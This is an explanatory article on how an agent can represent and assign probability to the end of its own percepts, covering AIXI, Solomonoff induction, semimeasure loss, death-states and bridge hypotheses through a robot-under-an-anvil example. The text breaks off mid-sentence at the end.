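# How an agent should assign probability to its own destruction and to the end of its experience

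## What does it mean for an agent to predict its own destruction?

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in information and uses it to choose actions. Formal theories of learning usually treat an agent as a predictor that forms expectations about its next observation and corrects them when the observation comes. But a physical agent can burn, sink or lose its power supply, and after some of these accidents it has no next observation. How it should estimate the chance of that beforehand is an open problem. Work on this problem draws on algorithmic information theory (which measures how simple data are by the length of the computer programs that produce them), the theory of agents that are parts of their own world, and the philosophy of beliefs about oneself.

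A robot stands in a workshop beneath an anvil, which hangs from a bolt that may be loose. The robot has one camera that takes a picture every second, a memory that holds all the pictures so far, and a computer that works out what the next picture will probably be. If the anvil falls, four things could happen to the robot.

- **Something new.** The anvil misses, and the camera shows a dented floor and a cloud of dust. The robot has no such picture in its memory, but this is still a picture.
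- **Black.** The anvil smashes the lens. The computer goes on running and a frame still arrives every second, with every pixel dark.
- **Lost memory.** The anvil clips the memory unit. Pictures keep coming and the robot keeps predicting, without the morning's record to predict from.
- **Nothing.** The anvil flattens the computer along with everything else. No frame arrives, then or later.

In the second case, the black frames are still data. The robot can count them, compare them with the night it spent in a cupboard, and conclude that the lens has gone. In the last case, it has no frames to compare and no working computer to do it. People who imagine being dead tend to imagine a long darkness, which is the second case.

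### Percepts and histories

The standard vocabulary makes the difference exact. At each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (here, the picture) and a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. The history is the alternating sequence of actions and percepts up to the present. An agent is a rule that maps each possible history to a next action.

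*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses this vocabulary to define death in two ways. Under the first definition, the agent dies at a step if the environment returns no percept. The agent is a rule that needs a history ending in a percept, so without one it cannot act and the exchange halts. Under the second, the agent enters a death-state, a trap in which it receives the same percept at every later step, whatever it does. These definitions formalise "nothing" and "black" respectively. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that only maximises reward assigns each plan the same value under both definitions, provided the repeated percept carries a reward of zero.

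So the distinction sometimes makes no difference to an agent's choices, but it matters more for its beliefs. A robot that expects endless black expects to still exist and receive frames. After a thousand black frames, it could still reasonably give some weight to the hypothesis that a mechanic will fit a new lens.

A robot that loses its memory still has percepts afterward. It might notice that the workshop clock has jumped, or find a dent in its casing that it has no record of acquiring. However, the accident has altered the robot that must interpret these clues. Only the "nothing" case leaves the robot without any clue, because a clue would have to be a percept, and in that case the robot has no more percepts.

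### Learning from evidence

A prior probability is the probability an agent gives to a hypothesis before it takes some piece of evidence into account, and a posterior probability is the one it gives afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) ÷ P(evidence)

Suppose the robot's prior probability that the bolt is loose is 20%. An anvil on a loose bolt sways in 60% of pictures, and one on a tight bolt sways in 10%, because of draughts. The next picture shows the anvil swaying. Out of 100 cases, 20 have a loose bolt, and the anvil sways in 12 of those. The other 80 have a tight bolt, and the anvil sways in 8 of those. So 12 of the 20 swaying anvils hang from loose bolts, and the robot's posterior probability that the bolt is loose is 60%.

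Now suppose the robot assigns 50% to each of two other hypotheses. The first is that a falling anvil will end its percepts, and the second is that a falling anvil will leave it with a black picture. Then the anvil falls. If a black picture arrives, the robot's probability for the first hypothesis drops to zero, because the picture had zero probability under that hypothesis. If the first hypothesis is true, no picture arrives and the robot never applies the rule. So the robot can't raise its probability for the first hypothesis by watching it come true, though it could raise it beforehand on other grounds.

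An agent's prediction of its own destruction depends unusually heavily on its prior. Later observations usually correct a poor prior, which limits the harm it does, but here the correction would have to come from a percept of being destroyed, and the agent can't have one.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a general way to set priors, which Soares (2015) explains in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*. The agent receives one bit, a 0 or a 1, at each turn and must predict the next. (The robot's pictures are long strings of bits, so this setup covers them too.) Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing the bits. A program that is L bits long gets a prior weight of 2 to the power −L, so each extra bit of length halves the weight. When a bit arrives, the agent discards every program that output a different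 bit or had already stopped producing output. It then predicts the next bit using the combined weight of the remaining programs.

This procedure is called Solomonoff induction. No real computer could carry it out, because it requires running infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. But Solomonoff proved in 1978 that its predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever the data come from a probability distribution that a program can compute.

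Soares's version scores each predictor by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the bits that actually came. A program may stop writing, so he runs the sum only as far as the program's last bit. Predicting the stop therefore doesn't improve a predictor's score. The predictor also has no way to express that prediction, because it outputs only the probability that the next bit is a 1 and assigns the rest to 0. This is a fair way to score predictions of sequences, but a robot under an anvil most needs to predict its own destruction, and it would get no credit for doing so.

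Solomonoff's agent only watches. In 2000 Marcus Hutter added actions and rewards to create AIXI, which *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) describes. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and output percepts, and shorter programs again get more weight. After each percept, AIXI discards the programs that don't match its history. It then calculates the expected reward of each possible plan up to some horizon and takes the first action of the best one. If the robot were AIXI and could either tug at the anvil's rope or roll aside, it would run every remaining program on both options, see what pictures and rewards each program returns, and compare the weighted totals.

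### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

In this model, the world affects the agent only through what the agent observes. Soares compares the setup to a wall with two narrow slits, one that lets sensory information in and one that lets actions out. An agent modeled this way is called Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are distinct things that interact. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses the buttons but does not suppose that the game is computing the player. Events in the game don't change how the player makes choices.

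*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the same point with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, so nothing in the game can fall on him. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She therefore has no clean input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. This last property is why an anvil is dangerous to her.

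An agent can also affect the world by a route that is not an action in the formal sense, just as the anvil affects the agent by a route that is not a percept. Soares describes a game in which a box holds ten prizes and allows each agent one. An agent can crack the box and take all ten, but only by a very heavy computation, and the box destroys its contents if a thermometer detects too much heat from the agent. Thinking hard is therefore enough to change the outcome.

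A Cartesian agent cannot fix this by adding itself to the list of things it models. Soares imagines a Solomonoff predictor that considers only programs that run for at most a fixed number of steps between observations. The predictor must simulate many of these programs, so it exceeds that limit itself, and so does any world that contains it. It therefore assigns zero probability to every world in which it exists. AIXI has no such limit, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes the related point that a world containing a second AIXI is outside the class of environments that AIXI considers.

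In *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014), a mock dialogue between a defender of Hutter's model and a critic, the critic guesses what AIXI would expect as an anvil falls on it. If all its past percepts came from a laboratory, it would probably expect to keep perceiving the laboratory. If it had learnt that grit on the lens spoils the view, it might expect to see better once the lens was gone. The critic makes a similar complaint about memory loss. AIXI could accurately predict what a sensor aimed at its own memory chips would report, but would still assume that its future choices will be based on intact memories.

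An agent can be Cartesian without also making the mistake of expecting to live forever. Someone playing a video game can believe that somebody will pull the plug at six o'clock, but can't easily work out the time from events in the game. A robot that treats the anvil as one more thing on the screen has the same difficulty.

### Where the question arose

The problem took its present form in 2013 and 2014, in a series of posts about naturalized induction on the forum LessWrong. Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction* defines this as the task of building a reasoning method that treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as part of the physical world it reasons about. The ideas came largely from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set them out in a Facebook discussion. The opening post, Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), argues that such a reasoner needs bridge hypotheses,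 which connect physical states with its experiences.

The anvil also comes from Yudkowsky. Some years earlier, he had predicted that AIXI, and a cut-down version of it that a computer could in principle run, would sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens" (quoted in the wiki entry *Anvil Problem*). He offered no proof with this prediction, but the difficulty does not depend on it, since even a robot that never goes near the rope needs to know whether to stand somewhere else.

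Two requirements follow from this work, and they are easy to confuse. First, the agent must be able to represent an end of experience, which means having at least one hypothesis in which its percepts stop. Second, it must assign that end a sensible probability, even though it can never observe it.

Adding a symbol for death is not enough to meet the first demand. The defender in *The Problem with AIXI* suggests using a new symbol, 2, alongside 0 and 1. The critic answers that the agent will predict a 2 as it predicts any other symbol, and then predict more 0s and 1s after it. To prevent this, the defender must either exclude every hypothesis in which anything but 2 follows a 2, or let the programs halt. Hutter's framework already allows for halting because it uses semimeasures, in which the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. But the meaning of the missing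 probability is disputed. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that interpreting it as total ignorance about what comes next is as natural as interpreting it as a chance of death.

A commenter on *Bridge Collapse*, another post in the series, put a more relaxed view to Bensinger (2014): an ordinary Cartesian agent can treat "this destroys me" as "this puts the world in a state where I can never again gain reward", and avoid it for that reason. Bensinger granted the point, but replied that an agent needs to know much more about the physical basis of its thinking than when it will die. The commenter's proposal meets the first demand quite well, at least for an agent that cares only about reward. It does little to meet the second, because the robot must still give the bleak hypothesis enough weight to make it roll aside, even though nothing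 in its history has been permanent.

A sensible probability of destruction is one close to the rate at which robots in the same situation are destroyed, even though the robot cannot check that rate itself. Suppose an engineer puts a thousand such robots under such anvils and finds a week later that 300 of them are scrap. A robot that had put its chance of destruction at 30% was about right, and one that had put it at one in a billion was badly wrong, although it had a hypothesis for the event and had made no mistake about any picture it received. The robot has to choose its probability before the bolt gives way, using a record in which every picture so far was followed by another.

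## Can an agent that only predicts its inputs expect them to stop?

Bensinger argues in *The Problem with AIXI* that AIXI, at least, can't expect its inputs to stop. Every hypothesis it considers is a program that prints percepts, so it can predict only strings of digits, and being crushed is not a string of digits. If the robot under the anvil were AIXI, it could give sensible probabilities to its next picture showing dust, a dented floor or solid black, but the options would not include getting no picture.

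Bensinger denies that AIXI can make up for this by learning from the fate of others. A person who has never died can still see what happens to people who fall off roofs, notice that they are built the same way, and stay back from the edge. Suppose an identical robot stands at the next bench, and its anvil falls first. The surviving robot receives a picture of its flattened twin, and a second later it receives another percept. It may well learn a reliable rule, such as that robots under fallen anvils stop moving, but this is a rule about what its pictures show.

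To conclude from this that its own pictures would stop, the survivor would have to see itself as the same kind of thing as its twin. AIXI can't do this, because none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains an AIXI.

A commenter on the dialogue proposed letting several robots like the twin read one another's camera feeds until they learnt that all their pictures were produced in the same way. If one robot were then crushed, the commenter argued, the others would see garbage on its feed, expect garbage on their own after a similar accident, and avoid anvils. They might avoid anvils if garbage came with poor rewards. But garbage is still a percept, so the robots would have learnt to expect a broken camera rather than an end to their percepts.

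The defender in Bensinger's dialogue also suggests that AIXI's planning horizon could represent death, since AIXI gives no weight to rewards beyond it. Bensinger replies that the programmer sets the horizon in advance, whereas an anvil can fall at any time before it. The defender then proposes deleting every hypothesis in which good rewards continue after a sign of imminent death. This would require somebody to list in advance every pattern of pixels that a camera might show just before its destruction.

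### Programs that fall silent

A simpler repair is to let the programs stop printing, which Hutter's framework already allows. Cole Wyeth, commenting on the dialogue years later, pointed out that even if no program contains an instruction to halt, some fall into an endless loop and never print again. A program that prints a thousand pictures and then loops forever amounts to the hypothesis that there are exactly a thousand pictures.

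An agent can't reliably exclude programs that stop printing, because it can't always tell whether a program has stopped for good. Suppose a program prints a thousand bits, then searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and prints its next bit only if it finds one. To know whether this program will print again, the agent would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that no such number exists. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Wyeth and Hutter explain that even to approximate Solomonoff's mixture, one must be able to list the predictors in it, and no algorithm can pick out the ones that never stop producing output.

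*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) shows that no computable predictor can eventually learn every sequence a program can generate. For any such predictor, we can write a program that runs it one step at a time and, at each step, outputs a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The predictor never learns that program's sequence. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction.

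A mixture of all the computable predictors that never stop would learn every endless computable sequence, so it can't be computable itself. Solomonoff began a way round this, which the mathematician Leonid Levin made precise around 1970. They included programs that may stop, and settled for a mixture that a computer can only approximate from below. The computer's estimate of each probability can only rise, but the computer can't tell how much further it has to go.

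So stopping programs are in the theory because nobody can sort them from the rest. Nobody put them there to represent death.

### Probabilities that add up to less than one

Write μ(x) for the probability that a sequence of bits begins with the string x. (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* warns against confusing this with the probability that x turns up somewhere in the sequence.) Under an ordinary probability measure, a sequence that begins with x must continue with a 0 or a 1, so

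μ(x) = μ(x0) + μ(x1)

and the empty string, with which every sequence begins, has probability 1. A semimeasure ν has to satisfy only the weaker condition

ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1)

The difference between the two sides is the semimeasure loss. Dividing by ν(x) gives the loss for a sequence that has already got as far as x:

loss after x = 1 − ν(0 | x) − ν(1 | x)

In the workshop, let a 1 mean that the anvil sways in the next picture, and a 0 that it hangs still. Suppose that after the morning's pictures a hypothesis gives probability 0.6 to a 1 and 0.3 to a 0. The loss is 1 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.1. If these probabilities stay the same at every step, the hypothesis gives a probability of 0.9 to at least one more picture, 0.81 to at least two, and about 0.35 to at least ten.

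Martin and colleagues write the same quantity for an agent that acts. After a history h and an action a,

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

where the sum runs over every percept e that the environment could return. They interpret L as the probability that the agent dies at that step. It depends on the action, so a hypothesis can give a loss of 0.3 to tugging the rope and 0.001 to rolling aside. The definition is also very general. Take any schedule of risks at all, say 10% now, nothing tomorrow and 50% the day after, and some semimeasure has exactly those losses.

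If ν is the true environment, L is the chance of receiving no percept. But AIXI doesn't know the true environment. It has only its mixture of programs, so its estimate of its probability of death is the mixture's loss. This is the average of the individual programs' losses, weighted by how much AIXI currently believes each one. A loss of 0.1 could therefore come from a single program that stops with a probability of 10%, or from ten equally weighted programs, one of which produces no more percepts while the other nine are certain to continue.

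A hypothesis that percepts will end is also of little use to an agent whose formula for valuing plans ignores endings. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter found in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that the traditional formula conditions on surviving forever, so an agent that follows it does not maximise its expected reward when the probabilities of the possible next percepts can sum to less than 1. They replaced it with a formula that adds up the rewards step by step, each weighted by the probability of getting that far, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, treats the new version as standard. They made the change because it makes AIXI easier to approximate, not to account for mortality, and they called whether an environment can reasonably end "a philosophical debate we do not want to engage in here". Bensinger's complaint is therefore weaker against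 the present AIXI than it was against the AIXI of 2014.

### The death-state

Martin and colleagues' other definition of death, the state in which the agent receives the same percept forever, looks quite different from a missing percept. Their Theorem 5 connects the two. It starts from any environment μ that may stop and builds a partner, μ′, that never does:

1. Add a new percept, D, that is not among the ordinary ones.
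2. Leave the probability of every ordinary percept as it was.
3. Give D whatever probability is missing.
4. Once D has come, make it come at every later step, whatever the agent does.
5. Attach a reward of 0 to D.

In the example, μ′ assigns probability 0.6 to a swaying anvil, 0.3 to a still one and 0.1 to D. These add up to 1, so μ′ is an ordinary probability measure and always returns a percept. D has to be a new percept rather than a black picture, because the robot has seen black pictures before, for instance in the cupboard, and light sometimes followed them.

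Every plan has the same value in μ as in μ′. A plan's value is a sum over each future step and each sequence of percepts that could lead up to it. Each term is the reward at that step, multiplied by the probability of the sequence and discounted for lateness. In μ′, sequences without a D have the same probabilities and rewards as in μ, so they contribute the same amount. Sequences with a D add nothing, because the reward is 0 from the first D onward.

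Suppose that each ordinary picture brings a reward of 1, that there is a 10% chance of an ending at each step, and that the robot cares equally about the next two pictures and about nothing after them. In μ, the plan is worth 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. In μ′, the first step is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 and the second is worth 0.81 × 1 + 0.19 × 0, so the total is also 1.71.

Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can plan sensibly around its death without explicitly representing it. The agent behaves as if death had a reward of 0, though this number isn't in its programming. This is dangerous if the rewards of living are negative, because the agent would then prefer death. Their conclusion is a good answer to Bensinger's claim that the agent needs a thought it can't have. The robot can decide to roll aside by weighting its future rewards by the chance that it will be there to receive them, without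 picturing nothingness.

They also suggest that the agreement between two such different definitions should give us confidence that both capture something fundamental about death. This is harder to accept, because they constructed μ′ by moving the missing probability onto D, so the two would agree whatever the missing probability was. If a hypothesis assigns an ending a probability of one in a billion when the anvil is already falling, μ′ assigns D one in a billion as well. The theorem shows that both notations express the same risk, but it doesn't show whether that risk is the right size.

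### Ordinary probability for endings

The death-state is also limited in practice, because Theorem 5 covers only agents that maximise reward. A robot might instead care whether it locked the workshop door before the end. Handling such goals requires assigning a value to "these percepts, and then nothing" and averaging over outcomes of that kind. Semimeasures make this awkward, because the usual definition of an average assumes that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1.

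Wyeth and Hutter restore the total by making the list of outcomes longer. The usual list contains every infinite sequence. Theirs also contains every finite one, where the finite sequence x stands for "exactly these symbols, and then no more". They prove that each semimeasure ν that gives 1 to the empty string corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability measure P on this longer list, such that

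ν(x) = the total P-probability of all sequences, finite or infinite, that begin with x

The probability of stopping exactly at x is then the loss at x:

P(x) = ν(x) − ν(x0) − ν(x1)

With the workshop numbers, the probability that no further picture comes is 0.1. The probability of one swaying picture and then nothing is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the probability of one still picture and then nothing is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. These are probabilities as seen from the start. Once the robot has received a swaying picture, the probability that nothing follows is 0.06 / 0.6, or 10%. Since the risk is 10% at every step, the probabilities of all the finite sequences add up to 1, and the probability of an infinite run of pictures is 0.

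In Wyeth and Hutter's own example, by contrast, all the danger lies at the first step. Their semimeasure gives 1 to the empty string and 2^(−(n + 1)) to every string of n bits, for any n of at least 1. The two possible first bits get a quarter each, so half of the probability is missing at the first step, and none is missing after that. The corresponding P gives one half to receiving nothing at all and the other half to an endless series of fair coin tosses. Under P, an agent that receives a first bit will therefore keep receiving bits forever.

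The proof is a routine application of a standard theorem about extending measures, and it leaves little doubt that an ending can be expressed. An agent can hold a hypothesis on which its percepts stop, give that outcome an ordinary probability, and use it in its planning. However, Wyeth and Hutter note that P is unique only if the missing probability is interpreted as the probability that the sequence has terminated, and they are not convinced that this interpretation is right.

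### The missing forecast

Suppose the mixture contains ten programs with equal weight. Six predict that the anvil will sway in the next picture, three predict that it will hang still, and the tenth outputs nothing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing output as a prediction that there will be no next picture. But the tenth program may be stuck in a calculation, in which case it has made no prediction.

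Wyeth and Hutter propose a rival reading, in which the missing probability reflects a defect in the predictors. One can treat the mixture as a practical way to pool many predictions, without assuming that any of the programs truly describes the world. When a program stops producing output, the pool lacks that program's prediction, and the missing probability measures ignorance about what comes next.

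They express this ignorance with a set of admissible probability distributions, known in the theory of imprecise probability as a credal set. A distribution p over infinite sequences belongs to the set if

p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A

The semimeasure thus gives a lower limit for each outcome's probability, and the missing probability can be divided among the outcomes in any way. In the workshop, the tenth forecaster might have said "sway" or "still", or split its probability between them, so the probability that the anvil sways is between 0.6 and 0.7, and the probability that it stays still is between 0.3 and 0.4. In the coin-tossing example, where half of the probability is missing at the first step, the probability that the first bit is a 1 can be anything from 1/4 to 3/4.

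Every distribution in this set is over infinite sequences, so each assigns probability 1 to the robot always receiving another picture. A robot that interprets its losses this way is certain that it will see something, even though it is unsure what. Ignorance may well be the better explanation of why programs stop producing output, but a robot that adopts this interpretation again cannot expect an anvil to end its percepts.

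Solomonoff's own remedy removes the ending more bluntly. It strikes the tenth forecaster off the panel and rescales the votes of the other nine:

normalised probability of y after x = ν(y | x) ÷ (ν(0 | x) + ν(1 | x))

Normalisation raises the probability of the swaying anvil from 0.6 to 0.6 ÷ 0.9, about 0.667, and that of the still one from 0.3 to about 0.333. Because the new probabilities add up to 1 after every history, the loss is always 0. Martin and colleagues call an environment without loss "safe", so normalisation makes any environment safe by this definition. It discards all the probability that a hypothesis gives to percepts ending, however high that probability is. If a hypothesis gives the falling anvil a probability of 0.999999 of ending all percepts, and leaves one in a million for a picture of a dented floor, normalisation makes the dented floor certain.

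The table shows what happens to the missing 0.1 under each treatment.

| Treatment of the missing 0.1 | Anvil sways | Anvil hangs still | No picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Ignorance | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0 |
| Normalisation | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |

Bensinger's original complaint is right about a normalised predictor, which assigns no probability to its inputs ending. Normalisation has other drawbacks too. Wyeth and Hutter know of no canonical way to redistribute the lost probability, let alone one that keeps the useful property of approximation from below. They leave open that someone may find a version with a good philosophical justification.

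### Does the loss rise when the anvil falls?

If one accepts the termination reading anyway, the robot has an estimate of its chance of destruction, which should be high under a loose anvil and low in an empty field. Wyeth and Hutter report that they know of no strong argument that the loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. Martin and colleagues don't supply one. They argue that the reading is intuitive and that their two definitions agree, and they prove that AIXI's estimate shrinks as it survives, however much danger it is really in.

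AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying may match the actual danger poorly. A program can stop by counting its pictures and quitting at a set number, and AIXI gives such a program more weight if the number takes few bits to specify. The number 1,048,576 is 2 to the power 20, so it takes fewer bits than most of its neighbours. A robot that receives one picture a second reaches it on the thirteenth day. All else being equal, AIXI's estimate would rise slightly at that moment and then fall again, whether or not the robot was in danger.

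Bensinger raised a more direct objection to letting programs halt at all. Any program that reproduces the robot's history and then stops when the anvil lands can be shortened by deleting the part that makes it stop. The shorter program goes on printing, and it fits the history equally well because the robot's pictures have never stopped. If "stop when the computer is crushed" takes 20 extra bits, the stopping program gets about a millionth of the weight of the shorter one. For the robot to arrive at a 30% chance of destruction, the stopping programs would together need three sevenths of the weight of the programs that carry on, which is what they would get if the instruction to stop took only about 1.2 bits.

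The defender in the dialogue argues that AIXI is very good at spotting patterns, so it should be able to foresee an ending. Given 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, it would expect a 2 and might then expect zeros forever. Bensinger replies that running down to zero continues a trend in the numbers, whereas an ending is more like PINEAPPLE coming after 6, 4, 2. A robot's life doesn't look like a countdown either, because in its experience every dark spell has given way to light and every punishment has stopped. He asks the reader to imagine a morning of improbable toaster injuries, which would give little reason to expect the next attempt at toast to end the universe.

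This objection is strong, but it assumes that stopping always takes an extra instruction, which Wyeth disputes in a comment on the dialogue. He grants that the probability of a program falling silent eventually approaches zero, but sees no reason why silence can't sometimes be the most plausible hypothesis. In an exchange with another commenter, Bensinger argued that a halting program is closer to a prediction that everything ends than to a picture of a world without AIXI. The commenter replied that the programs can model whole universes, including states in which the agent no longer exists, and that only their output has to be about the agent's inputs.

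If the commenter is right, the number of extra bits a program needs to end its output depends on how it gets the robot's pictures from its model of the workshop. One program might model the whole workshop, then find the camera and copy its pixels. Once the modeled camera is flattened, the program searches for it forever and prints nothing more, so the ending needs no extra bits. A second program might model the same workshop but copy whatever is at a certain spot above the bench. After the anvil falls, it goes on printing numbers read off a heap of scrap, and it would need an extra instruction to stop. Both programs model the bolt, the anvil and the wreckage in the same way, and both fit every picture so far. The robot's estimate of its own danger depends on which program is shorter, not on how often anvils crush robots. AIXI can therefore represent its own ending, but nobody has shown that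 it would give that ending a probability close to the true one.

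## What must a bridge hypothesis contain for experience to be able to end?

The program that copies the camera's pixels and the one that copies a spot above the bench differ only in their bridge hypothesis, or bridge, which connects the modelled workshop to the robot's pictures. Whether the robot can expect its percepts to end depends on what percepts, if any, its bridge assigns once the modelled robot is crushed.

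### Cai and the tiles

In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Bensinger explains bridges through an imaginary agent called Cai. Cai sees four patches of colour at a time, each of them cyan, yellow or magenta, and has to predict the next four. So far it has seen

CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY

Cai assumes that the colours come from a world outside it, a square of nine tiles that are each white, grey or black. It takes itself to be the black tile in the middle. A tile affects only the tiles that share a side with it, so Cai can see only four neighbours, which it reads in the order south, west, north, east.

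A hypothesis about this world has two parts. The physical part gives the present shades of the tiles and the rules by which they change. The bridging part gives the colour Cai sees for each shade. Bensinger compares two hypotheses, A and B, that both fit all sixteen colours.

Hypothesis A has a simple bridge, in which black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta. The cyan in the third reading is awkward for A because the northern tile has looked yellow every other time. A therefore needs rules that turn this tile black for a moment and then white again. Grey and white tiles that touch swap shades, except that a white tile between a white one and a grey one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white one. Under these rules the next reading should be CYCM, because the tiles have the same shades as they did two readings ago.

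Hypothesis B keeps only the rule that touching grey and white tiles swap shades. Under B, the northern tile was grey in the third reading and looked cyan because Cai sees grey tiles to the north as black. This moves the complication from the physics to Cai's eyesight. B fits the past as well as A but predicts different colours later.

If the prior depends on total length, moving complexity between the physics and the bridge matters only if the total changes. Suppose hypothesis A uses 50 bits for physics and 10 for the bridge, while B uses 35 and 25. Both total 60 bits, so they get equal weight. Bensinger warns against ignoring the complexity of either part. If an agent ignored the bridge's complexity, it could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each atom to some complex experience. If it insisted on the simplest possible bridge, it would conclude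 that the world consists of objects shaped like its own mental states.

### The case for keeping bridges

A commenter on the post objected that bridges only make hypotheses easier to handle. Cai could write each hypothesis as a Python program, with or without a separate bridging part, and either version would predict the same colours. On this view, Cai's real hypothesis is the behaviour of the whole program, whether or not it is divided into world and eyesight.

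Bensinger defends bridges in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), though he admits they are awkward. An agent might penalise complexity in the bridge too much or too little relative to complexity in the physics. A bridge that suits one brain might also fail once somebody extends its visual cortex onto new hardware. But learning from experience takes one process that receives data and another that holds expectations. If Cai had only the data, it would see a series of colours without considering what they predict. If it had only the expectations, it would have a fixed picture of some tiles. If it had both but no bridge, it would have beliefs about grey tiles and a stream of magenta patches, and the patches would never count as evidence about the tiles. Bensinger knows of only one possible way round this, updateless decision theory, which does away with updating hypotheses altogether.

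The designers could instead fix the bridge in advance. Bensinger objects that designers don't know for certain how an agent's percepts arise from its hardware, and that the hardware may change. In *The Problem with AIXI*, he describes AIXI as having a fixed bridge. Its percepts are whatever the environment program prints, and it cannot doubt this.

The division affects what an ending means, because an ending can go in either part, though the commenter is right that it doesn't affect which colours Cai should expect. In one program, the whole workshop vanishes when the anvil lands. In another, the workshop carries on as usual but the bridge supplies no more pictures. Both programs stop producing pictures at the same moment, but only the second describes the scrap that an engineer would find afterwards, and a robot that cares whether it locked the door needs the second. The first program's physics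 is also odd, since the workshop did not vanish when an anvil flattened the robot at the next bench.

### A value for "no percept"

In a comment below his defence of bridge hypotheses, Bensinger says that if an agent can die or become fully unconscious, a complete bridge should include the physical conditions that go with "the absence of any introspection or data". He includes introspection because data need not come from outside the agent. A robot might sense how much of its memory is in use, and if an anvil smashed only its camera, that sense would still supply percepts.

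To put this exactly, let W be the set of possible states of the world and E the set of possible percepts. A bridge is a function

b : W → E ∪ {∅}

where ∅ stands for "no percept". The physical part of a hypothesis supplies a series of states w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, one for each moment. The bridge turns each state into a percept or into ∅, and the agent's percepts are the resulting series with every ∅ left out. A bridge is total if it gives a percept for every state in W, and partial if it gives ∅ for at least one. Experience ends at time T if

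b(w_t) = ∅ for every t from T onwards

A terminating hypothesis needs both a partial bridge and physics that takes the world into the ∅ states and keeps it there. If the physics is uncertain, the probability of entering such a state shows up as semimeasure loss. The missing probability therefore has a definite meaning within the hypothesis, although Wyeth and Hutter hesitate to interpret it as a chance of death.

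Someone can write a total bridge without meaning to. A commenter on *Building Phenomenological Bridges* imagined AIXI working out which physical quantities its inputs came from. If the inputs were stored in a row of capacitors, AIXI might define them as "the electric field at these points". An electric field has a value at every point, so this definition would still supply inputs after an anvil had destroyed the capacitors. Yudkowsky endorsed this analysis.

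The same commenter considered a function that is undefined once the machine is gone. AIXI would then have to switch to some other model of its inputs. If its rewards had been poor, it might even favour its own destruction, because it would expect rewards closer to average under the new model. So a bridge hypothesis must return ∅ for a crushed robot. If it is merely undefined there, the agent will look for another source of percepts.

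Elsewhere in the comments, two readers argued about whether AIXI would protect the bit that records its reward. One said that a bit can be 0 or 1 but has no value "destroyed". The other replied that a physical bit does, because it is a capacitor in a memory chip. Both were right, since the capacitor belongs to W and the 0 or 1 belongs to E. The bridge hypothesis must specify what E contains, if anything, after the capacitor is destroyed.

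The table compares two bridges for the robot. The total bridge reads the charge at a fixed place, where the robot's memory chip happens to be. The partial bridge reads the charge in the chip itself, and only while the computer is working.

| State of the robot | Total bridge | Partial bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Running under the anvil | Picture of the workshop | Picture of the workshop |
| Running in a dark cupboard | Black picture | Black picture |
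| Switched off | Black picture | ∅ |
| Crushed | Black picture | ∅ |

A black picture adds a percept to the robot's history, whereas ∅ adds nothing. ∅ also differs from the death-percept D in Martin and colleagues' proof. The agent receives D repeatedly, so they note that its policy must strictly be extended to cover histories containing D. No history contains ∅, so the robot needs no rule for what to do after it.

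A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* doubted that bridges add anything. Suppose AIXI holds a magnifying glass up to its camera and the room turns upside down. It finds that gravity still points the same way and concludes that the glass flips the picture. The commenter asked how a bridge differs from another such lens, and what separates reading glasses from retinas. For an agent that can be destroyed, a large part of the answer is that a bridge can output ∅, meaning no experience at all, while a lens always leaves the agent with a picture, even if it is black.

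### Zeros or silence

Suppose the robot has run without a break since its first picture. Two programs share the same physics, in which the bolt gives way at noon tomorrow. The first, Zeros, uses the total bridge, so from noon it prints zeros forever, which amount to black pictures. The second, Silence, uses the partial bridge and prints nothing after noon.

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) defines the probability of a string under Solomonoff's prior as the total weight of every program whose output begins with that string. Both programs' output begins with the robot's pictures so far, so both count toward the probability of those pictures, whatever they print later.

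Bayes' rule for comparing them is

odds after the pictures = prior odds × P(pictures | Zeros) ÷ P(pictures | Silence)

Each program gives the actual pictures a probability of 1, so the odds never move from where they began. If Zeros is L bits long and Silence is L + 3, the prior odds are

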